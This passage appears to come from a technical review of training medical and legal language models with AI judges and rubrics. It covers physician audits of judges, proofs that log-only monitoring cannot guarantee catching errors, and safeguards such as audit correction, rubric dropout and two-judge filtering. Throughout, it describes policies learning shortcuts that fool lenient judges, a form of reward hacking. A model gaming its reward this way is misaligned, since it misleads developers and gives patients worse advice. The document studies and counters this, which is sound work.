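*InfiMed-ORBIT* had six AI judges grade answers to 200 cases and selected the 60 on which they disagreed most. A physician then labelled the criteria without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the physician 79.6% of the time. Hard cases are useful for finding errors, but this figure probably understates how well the model does on ordinary ones. The physician also considered 9.3% of the criteria, about 64 items, not clinically meaningful, so no judge could apply them usefully.

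This audit is limited evidence about the reward, because GPT-OSS-120B only compared models during development, while Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the rewards. The audited answers also came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, not from the policy in training. On the full 200 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts had a kappa of 0.415 with GPT-4.1's, compared with 0.653 for GPT-OSS-120B, so the physician's result can't be assumed to apply to Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge.

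The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999 for the six judges, but their average kappa was only 0.439. The paper attributes this gap to lopsided verdicts. However, alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, so lopsided verdicts should not produce a gap that large, and kappa is the safer figure.

The two audits of NPCBench show how much an audit's results depend on which answers are sampled. The targeted audit concentrated on answers where judges disagreed, scores differed widely or patient safety was at stake, along with some expected to be clearly good or bad. It started with 811 labels on 48 answers, but the researchers dropped 17 answers that were cut off too early to judge. The expanded audit used nine models' answers to six cases, 54 answers in all.

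| Judge | Targeted audit | Expanded audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Anyone choosing a judge from the targeted audit alone would have picked GPT-OSS-120B, which did worst on the larger sample. Wang and colleagues kept it as the main judge for the benchmark and published both results.

In the expanded audit, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians on 51.8% of the criteria they judged true of an answer and 85.8% of those they judged untrue. Combined with the 70.5% overall agreement, these figures imply that physicians rejected about a quarter of the criteria it marked as true. Some of those criteria describe errors, so marking them as true does not give the answer undeserved credit. The judge also missed many criteria that were true, and when it misses one that describes an error, the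 answer avoids a deduction.

The audit's 1,013 labels came from only six cases, which makes the 70.5% figure less precise. If the labels were independent, its margin of error would be about 3 points either way. Accounting for the shared cases gives an interval of 66.2% to 77.7%, about as wide as it would be with 240 independent labels.

### A large panel can check something else

For *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing the training data for a Chinese medical model. They scored reasoning examples for accuracy, structure, completeness, terminology and clinical value, and corrected some of them. At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 examples that remained. That averages about 3,900 approvals per physician, or about 90 per working day. Nearly half of the reviewers were residents in their first or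 second year.

The model was first trained to imitate these examples, then trained with GRPO on about 10,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. A reward model scored its responses against medical-ethics criteria. The physicians reviewed the examples but not the reward model. Having two specialists audit 1,150 of the reward model's verdicts would have taken less than 1% as many labels as that review.

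Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist later compared the finished model with junior doctors on 30 medication-safety cases. They rated the model's answers higher for medication safety and found no significant difference in correctness. The comparison is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't measure how often the reward model was right.

### Does better agreement produce a better policy?

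*InfiMed-ORBIT* offers a rare test of whether judges that agree better with a reference model also train better policies. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy once with each of four judges. They had measured how well each judge agreed with the reference, GPT-4.1, on single criteria (kappa) and on how they ranked cases by answer quality (rank correlation). GPT-OSS-120B scored all the trained policies on HealthBench-Hard.

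| Training judge | Kappa with GPT-4.1 | Rank correlation with GPT-4.1 | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.235 | 0.391 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 0.650 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.415 | 0.696 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 | 0.806 | 17.2 |

The untrained policy scored 7.2, and training with even the weakest judge nearly doubled that score. Rank correlation predicts the results better than kappa does. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on more individual criteria than Qwen3-30B-A3B did, but it ranked the cases slightly less well and produced a weaker policy. GPT-OSS-20B is the exception to this pattern, but its run lasted 140 steps and the others lasted 200. In another comparison in the paper, a run that appears to use Qwen3-30B-A3B reached only 15.3 after 140 steps.

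This fits the view that how a reward judge ranks answers matters most, but four judges is a very small sample. The rank correlation also compares answers to different cases, while GRPO compares answers to the same case. Both the reference and the final grader were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show which judge would produce the policy physicians prefer.

### Specialists disagree too

An audit should not require a reward judge to agree perfectly with specialists, because specialists do not agree perfectly with each other. Buckley and colleagues collected scores from 11 physicians on answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They counted two scores as agreeing if the difference was at most one point on a five-point scale, or at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

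| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of three frontier models with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published teaching cases | 92% | 87% |
| Diagnosis in emergency patients | 88% | 91% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% |

Agreement of 68% with physicians is good for a judge on structured diagnostic reasoning but would be poor on treatment decisions. The comparison slightly favours the models because their scores were compared with a settled or average physician score, which is less erratic than one physician's opinion. The best model also changed with the task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on only about 30% of answers.

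Specialists' mistakes also distort the measured over-credit rate, especially when the true rate is low. Suppose 5 of a judge's 100 credits are false and the specialists label 5% of criteria wrongly. They will reject about 4.75 of the false credits and about 4.75 of the 95 sound ones, so the measured rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. Rechecking the rejected credits takes little work and corrects much of this error, though checking only those would slightly understate the rate because it misses false credits the specialists accepted.

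The choice of panel also matters. PrecepTron learned each task from physician scores on 2 to 46 cases, and its agreement on diagnostic reasoning rose from 46% to 61%. Buckley and colleagues point out that it also takes on its panel's preferences and biases. The surgeons and family doctors in *CLR-voyance* wanted different things from an answer, so a judge trained on one group could fail an audit by the other. ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark from 2026, pairs a large AI judge with a smaller one trained to reproduce expert-aligned grading. Its judges, like PrecepTron, score answers rather than supply rewards.

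Physicians and a judge can also agree when the rubric they share is too generous. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of a case, it earned at least 80% of the points on four of five treatment questions. They suggest the rubrics may reward good guesses as well as clinical reasoning. A policy trained on those rubrics could score well without learning to use the rest of the case.

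### When to repeat the audit

An audit done before training goes out of date even if the judge stays the same, because training changes what the policy writes. A new judge version, grading prompt or set of rubrics also requires a new audit.

Repeat audits can be much smaller if they only need to detect a large change. Suppose the first audit found an over-credit rate of 10%. At each later check, specialists label 50 newly credited criteria, each from a different answer, and the developer pauses training if they reject 10 or more. If the rate is still 10%, this rule pauses training by mistake about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, the rule detects the change 96% of the time. But it would detect a rise to 15% only about 20% of the time, so small checks can't replace an occasional full audit.

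There is no agreed over-credit rate below which a judge is safe to train on. Even a few errors can do harm if the policy can learn to trigger them, so the developer should look for common features in the credits the specialists rejected as well as counting them. The developer should also set stricter limits for criteria where a false credit could hurt someone. A judge that fails only on certain criteria could still supply rewards for the others.

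## Using expert labels and other safeguards during training

A developer can use specialist labels both to decide whether to stop training and to update the model. The labels are expensive, but analyzing the training log is not a guaranteed substitute. Moya and colleagues proved that no method using the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Several cheaper safeguards help in practice, though researchers have so far measured their benefits only with AI judges.

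### Why the training log is not enough

Suppose a lenient judge accepts two kinds of answer to the bicarbonate question, one recommending 150 mEq and the other 780 mEq. Suppose also that the same training takes place in two worlds that differ only in which dose is right.

1. Both runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, so the policy writes the same answers.
2. The judge's verdicts don't depend on which dose is right, so the rewards are also the same.
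3. The same answers and rewards produce the same update, so the two policies are still identical at the next step.
4. This repeats at every step, so the two logs match however long training lasts.

The log here can include every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Three results follow because the logs match.

Proposition 4.1 concerns detecting whether errors exist. Any alarm based on the log goes off equally often whether both doses are acceptable or 780 mEq is dangerous, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

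Proposition 4.2 concerns identifying the errors. Even a developer who knows that one of the doses is wrong can't tell from the log which one. A method that labels 780 mEq as the error is right in one world and wrong in the other, and guessing at random is wrong half the time in both.

An intervention succeeds if it makes the wrong dose rarer without making the right dose rarer. The wrong dose is 780 mEq in one world and 150 mEq in the other. An intervention that uses only the log changes the policy in the same way in both worlds, so it must fail in at least one of them (Proposition 4.3).

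The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much the share of accepted errors can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. If K is the KL divergence from the starting model, the share can change by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points.

The proofs cover every possible truth consistent with the judge's verdicts, including absurd ones. A physician would recognize that 780 mEq is dangerous, and a strong AI model probably would too. That knowledge rules out one of the two worlds, so the argument no longer applies. The propositions therefore don't imply that every monitor fails. The AI agent that found all six planted biases in the HealthBench and VerInstruct runs could read the answers and use general knowledge about what belongs in them.

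### What an expert label adds

If a physician marks an answer recommending 780 mEq as wrong, that one label determines which of the possible cases applies to the training. Moya and colleagues use such labels in projected audit correction, which adjusts each update to counter the errors auditors have found.

The simplest correction, pushing the policy directly away from those errors, can also make right answers less common, because right and wrong answers often share features such as thoroughness. The projected correction avoids this by removing the part of the push that would change how often the judge accepts answers.

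Let g be the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise acceptance fastest, and let h be the same for audited errors. The corrected update is

g − λ × [h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g]

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in square brackets is at right angles to g, so the correction leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged for the moment. If the judge accepts every correct answer, accepted answers consist only of correct answers and errors. Any reduction the correction makes in errors must then appear as an equal increase in correct answers.

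Suppose a policy has only two adjustable features, thoroughness and padding. More thoroughness increases correct answers and accepted errors equally, while more padding turns correct answers into errors. Let g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 0.4) and λ = 10. The table shows how fast each kind of answer becomes more common, in arbitrary units.

| Update | Accepted answers | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
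|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's reward only | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| With direct correction | −4.0 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| With projected correction | +1.0 | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The direct correction reduces errors fastest, but it makes the policy less thorough, so the policy loses some correct answers. The projected correction reduces padding without changing thoroughness.

Theorem 5.1 gives the condition for this to work. Errors fall and correct answers rise at a given moment if

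λ‖h⊥‖² > g · h

where h⊥ is the expression in square brackets. The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is how fast the judge's reward is making errors more common. In the example, 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, which is more than 0.5, so the condition holds. Any λ above about 3.1 would be enough.

The theorem also limits the share of accepted answers that are errors, q, over a whole period of training:

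q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + [D / (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is the judge's reward's strongest push toward errors during that period, and κ measures how well the audits keep supplying a useful direction. For example, if D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the limit approaches 5% regardless of the starting share.

These guarantees hold only if the labels are accurate and the judge accepts every correct answer. They also assume that the audit catches every kind of error that the policy might produce and the judge would accept, which no panel could do in medicine or law. Auditing part of the output can still work if the errors that specialists find are similar enough to the ones they miss that training against the first also reduces the second. Systematic mistakes by the specialists would steer the policy in the wrong direction.

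### Results on small tasks

Moya and colleagues first tested the correction on contextual bandits, simplified tasks where a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses and every probability can be calculated exactly. Correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers each started at a third of the total. With a small neural network as the policy, the projected correction reduced errors and increased correct answers throughout, while the direct correction at first reduced both. Ordinary training and a penalty that used only the judge's reward both made errors more common. When auditors labelled only a small, fixed part of the possible answers, many errors remained.

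The researchers returned to the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had produced a policy whose answers were accepted 99.4% of the time and correct 2.2% of the time. They audited a random sample of the accepted answers and gave each error they found more weight to make up for the answers they didn't audit. For example, when they audited a quarter of the answers, each error counted four times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. The starting policy scored 30.5%.

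| Share of accepted answers audited | Direct correction | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the labels. The projection helped the policy learn sooner but did not raise the final score. With full auditing, the policy was correct on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the direct correction.

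This is a toy task with known answers, not specialist work. A program produced the audit labels, so they took no expert time and were always right, and nearly all the errors were of one kind. With a quarter of the accepted answers audited, the correction used about 72 labels in a run of 320 answers. At that rate, physicians would have to read about 225,000 of the million or so answers in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A real run might need a much smaller proportion, since errors of the same kind recur, but medical errors are far more varied than copied digits.

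The correction can address both rubric gaps and judge errors if specialists label whole answers as right or wrong, but only judge errors if they just check whether each criterion is met. It would need adapting for rubrics that give partial credit, because the theory covers only rewards of 0 or 1. Specialists have not yet supplied labels for it or compared the resulting policies.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

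Developers can also use early stopping, which means keeping a version of the policy from before its quality fell. That version is hard to find without expert labels or an answer key like the court judgments that Hu and colleagues used.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes normally with how it writes when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric and without it:

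gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The log-probability is usually lower without the rubric, so the gap is normally negative. Suppose it averages −0.70 per token without the rubric and −0.50 with it, which makes the gap −0.20. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them, the gap should rise toward zero. If the policy instead learns to write answers that only fool the judge, its normal answers may stop getting closer to the ones it writes from the rubric, and the gap would then stop rising.

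Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two measures that mostly rise during training will correlate. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. With the weak judge, this happened partway through training, and the gap then levelled off or widened again. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint. The training judge's own reward always peaked at or near the end, so it was no use for deciding when to stop.

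The gap also worked for larger policies trained with the weak judge on medical questions:

| Policy size | Step where the gap peaked | Step where the reference score peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak left the reference judges' score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward. The gap therefore located the best checkpoint well, but choosing that checkpoint improved the score only slightly.

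One possible flaw is that the gap could also close if the policy got worse at following the rubric when shown it. The researchers checked this in the weak-judge runs. With the rubric visible, the medical policy's score from the reference judges stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. The score never exceeded 0.38 without the rubric, so the answers written with it were a stable and much better basis for comparison.

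This success doesn't conflict with the propositions of Moya and colleagues, which rule out only a guarantee. The gap uses only the policy's probabilities and the rubric's wording, neither of which depends on whether the accepted answers are right. It would therefore be the same in both of the imagined worlds and can't guarantee anything across them. The gap is a pattern observed in four main runs and two larger ones, where the policy already understood the criteria well enough to write good answers from them. It might fail with a policy that misunderstands the criteria, or with different rubrics.

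The gap also can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress toward answers written from that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving until the end, yet frontier models that compared whole answers without the rubric preferred the untrained policy. Using the gap to decide when to stop training therefore mainly helps against judge errors.

The extra computation is moderate. Each checkpoint requires 3,000 more answers from the policy and two probability calculations per answer, but no calls to another judge. The evidence for the benefit comes only from AI judges, because the reference panel produces the score that the gap tracks. A specialist audit of the chosen checkpoint and a few later ones would test whether the gap identifies the version that experts prefer.

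### Removing criteria at random

A shortcut is easier to learn if it earns the same credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this credit less regular by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward. The omitted criteria change at every step, but at least three criteria always stay in. Like ProRubric, it keeps the wording of the criteria and changes only how the verdicts become a reward.

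If the trainer leaves out some rubric criteria, it must leave out the same ones for every answer in a GRPO group. Suppose two equally good answers each meet five of ten criteria, but not the same five. If the trainer scored each answer on a different random half of the rubric, one might get 4 out of 5 and the other 1 out of 5, and the update would favour the first even though it is no better.

Dropout makes the reward for a shortcut noisier but does not lower its average relative to other answers. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points because it meets one 6-point criterion, and another leads by 6 points because it meets six 1-point criteria. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average 3 points. But the first answer loses its whole lead in half of the steps, while the second loses it in only one step in 64. Yang and colleagues suggest that the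 noisier reward slows the learning of tricks aimed at a single criterion, though they present this only as an intuition.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers on a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard for medicine or ResearchQA for science.

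Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising, to 72%. The difference between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The next table gives Claude's average score over steps 400–600, when the decline was under way, and the change with dropout in percentage points.

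| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

Dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest medical model, and dropping 60% lowered the 8B medical model's score by 0.5 points, possibly because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

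The medical gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout and got an average of 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. The two runs differed by about 3 points, as much as the largest medical gain in the table. The larger science gains are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

Dropping half the criteria during training also left most of the over-credit in place. For the 8B medical policy's answers at step 600, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but Claude rejected fell from 41.5% to 37.9%. In science, it fell from 43.4% to 34.7%.

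Dropout mainly slows the decline and does little to raise the peak. The 8B science policy trained without dropout reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint, about ten points higher than the policy trained with dropout averaged late in training. A developer who can find the peak would therefore gain more by stopping there than by adding dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is most useful when the peak is hard to find. Neither paper tried combining dropout with the self-internalization gap, which would be a natural next experiment.

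#### Near-duplicate criteria

Randomly omitting criteria works less well when several of them reward nearly the same thing. One medical rubric in the study covers nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation in young children. Two of its criteria give credit for stating that the injury is most common between the ages of 2 and 3. If the trainer drops each criterion independently with probability one half, both are missing in only a quarter of training steps. In the rest, an answer can still earn credit for that statement.

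Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. In Yang and colleagues' reported comparison, it beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in both subjects at all three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4B medical setting, where the researchers ran each method twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, independent dropout was 1.1 points better.

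Ordinary dropout needs no extra judge calls, and block dropout adds only one comparison of the criteria's wording before training. Both target shortcuts that satisfy particular criteria, whether because the judge is wrong or because a criterion is too easy. They can't supply a missing requirement, and they can sometimes drop one that matters for safety. The developers suggest exempting safety-critical criteria but did not test this.

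Physicians wrote the HealthBench-Hard criteria, but Claude applied them, and no specialists compared answers from policies trained with and without dropout.

### Using the judges' confidence and disagreement

A developer can also use two judges and trust the reward less when either is unsure or they disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each judge read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers used the probability that the judge gave to each possible rating, not just the rating it chose. From these they calculated an expected rating E and a confidence c:

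c = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

The reward is the average of the judges' expected ratings, weighted by each judge's confidence and divided by 5. For example, if one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4 and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4, their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and the first judge's rating gets more weight.

| | Expected rating | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
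| Judge A | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

- Weighted average: (1.0 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67
- Reward: 3.67 / 5 = 0.73

A plain average would give 0.70. If the two ratings differ by more than a set threshold (1.2 points in the medical runs), the trainer replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

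The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions and tested it on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade some of the policies. The scores are percentages.

| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | – |
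| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | – |
| Both, disagreements removed | 29.5 | – |
| Both, weighted and disagreements removed | 36.4 | 35.5 |

With this pair of judges, neither technique helped without the other. Together they beat the best single judge by 2.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the results and by 2.3 when GLM-5.3-Flash did. The regrading also shows why an independent grader is useful. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewards scored 3 points lower when another model graded it, while the policy trained on both judges' rewards scored only 1 point lower.

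The result depends heavily on the threshold. On half of the HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 36.5 with a threshold of 1.2 points but 23.5 with a threshold of 1.0, which is worse than no training. This suggests that the method is fragile, that results vary a lot between runs, or both. The researchers report only one medical run per setting. On a science test with known answers, where they trained each policy five times, the two-judge method scored 41.2% and the best single-judge method 40.6%, not a statistically significant difference.

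Liu and colleagues also examined the answers that the disagreement rule removed in some additional runs. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required the answer to say that doctors should not. An answer arguing that they could be justified in doing so got 4.99 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from the newer DeepSeek model used in those runs. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating for 99.6% of the removed answers, so the rule mostly removed answers that the more lenient judge might have rated too highly.

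The rule treats such an answer as neutral instead of penalizing it, even when the stricter judge is right. The researchers warn that this could discard a safety problem that only one judge noticed. Errors that both judges accept also stay in the reward, so if both accepted 780 mEq in the bicarbonate example, the second judge would not help catch the error.

Training with both judges cost $4.46 in fees for a run of 6,400 answers, compared with about $1 for GPT-4o-mini alone and $18.42 for GPT-4o, which produced a weaker policy. Scoring each batch took about twice as long as with one judge, though running the two in parallel would reduce the delay. The runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the method prevents the decline that appeared after step 240 in the dropout experiment.

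The method addresses errors that the judges don't share, but not gaps in the rubric. No specialists confirmed the gain. On the 132 HealthBench conversations classed as emergencies, all seven trained policies in the detailed breakdown scored below the untrained model, with the best two-judge policy 3.4 points below it. The average score could therefore improve while advice gets worse in emergencies, where mistakes matter most.

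### Updating the rubric or the judge

The safeguards above keep the same rubrics and judges throughout training. A developer could instead change them as the policy changes, because a rubric written in advance can miss behaviors that the policy develops later. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step for their own work. They cite *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), which revises rubrics this way by comparing pairs of answers.

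Suppose a policy that writes legal memos starts repeating its citations. Comparing a recent memo with an earlier one would make the repetition easy to notice, and a new rubric criterion could require each citation to support a separate point. This would fill a gap in the rubric, which neither a second judge nor random omission can do.

Updating the rubric during training also takes more work, because a person or another model has to keep comparing answers and writing criteria. The developer has to audit the judge again after each change. The reward curve also becomes harder to read, since rewards from before and after a change are not comparable. If an AI model writes the updates, it may overlook the same faults as the judge. As in the bicarbonate example, a new criterion helps only if whoever writes it knows something about correct answers that the old rubric and judge did not capture. A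 physician reviewing recent answers could supply that knowledge, and each criterion they wrote would affect every later answer it applied to, whereas a label covers only one answer.

DeepSeek instead updated the judge by retraining its proof verifier on the policy's newer and subtler errors. This targets judge errors directly, but each round requires new labels and more judge training. Experts supplied the early labels and later approved many of the final model's competition proofs, so this safeguard has more specialist confirmation than the others here. However, the experts did not compare the final model with one trained against an unchanged judge, so their grades don't show how much the retraining contributed.
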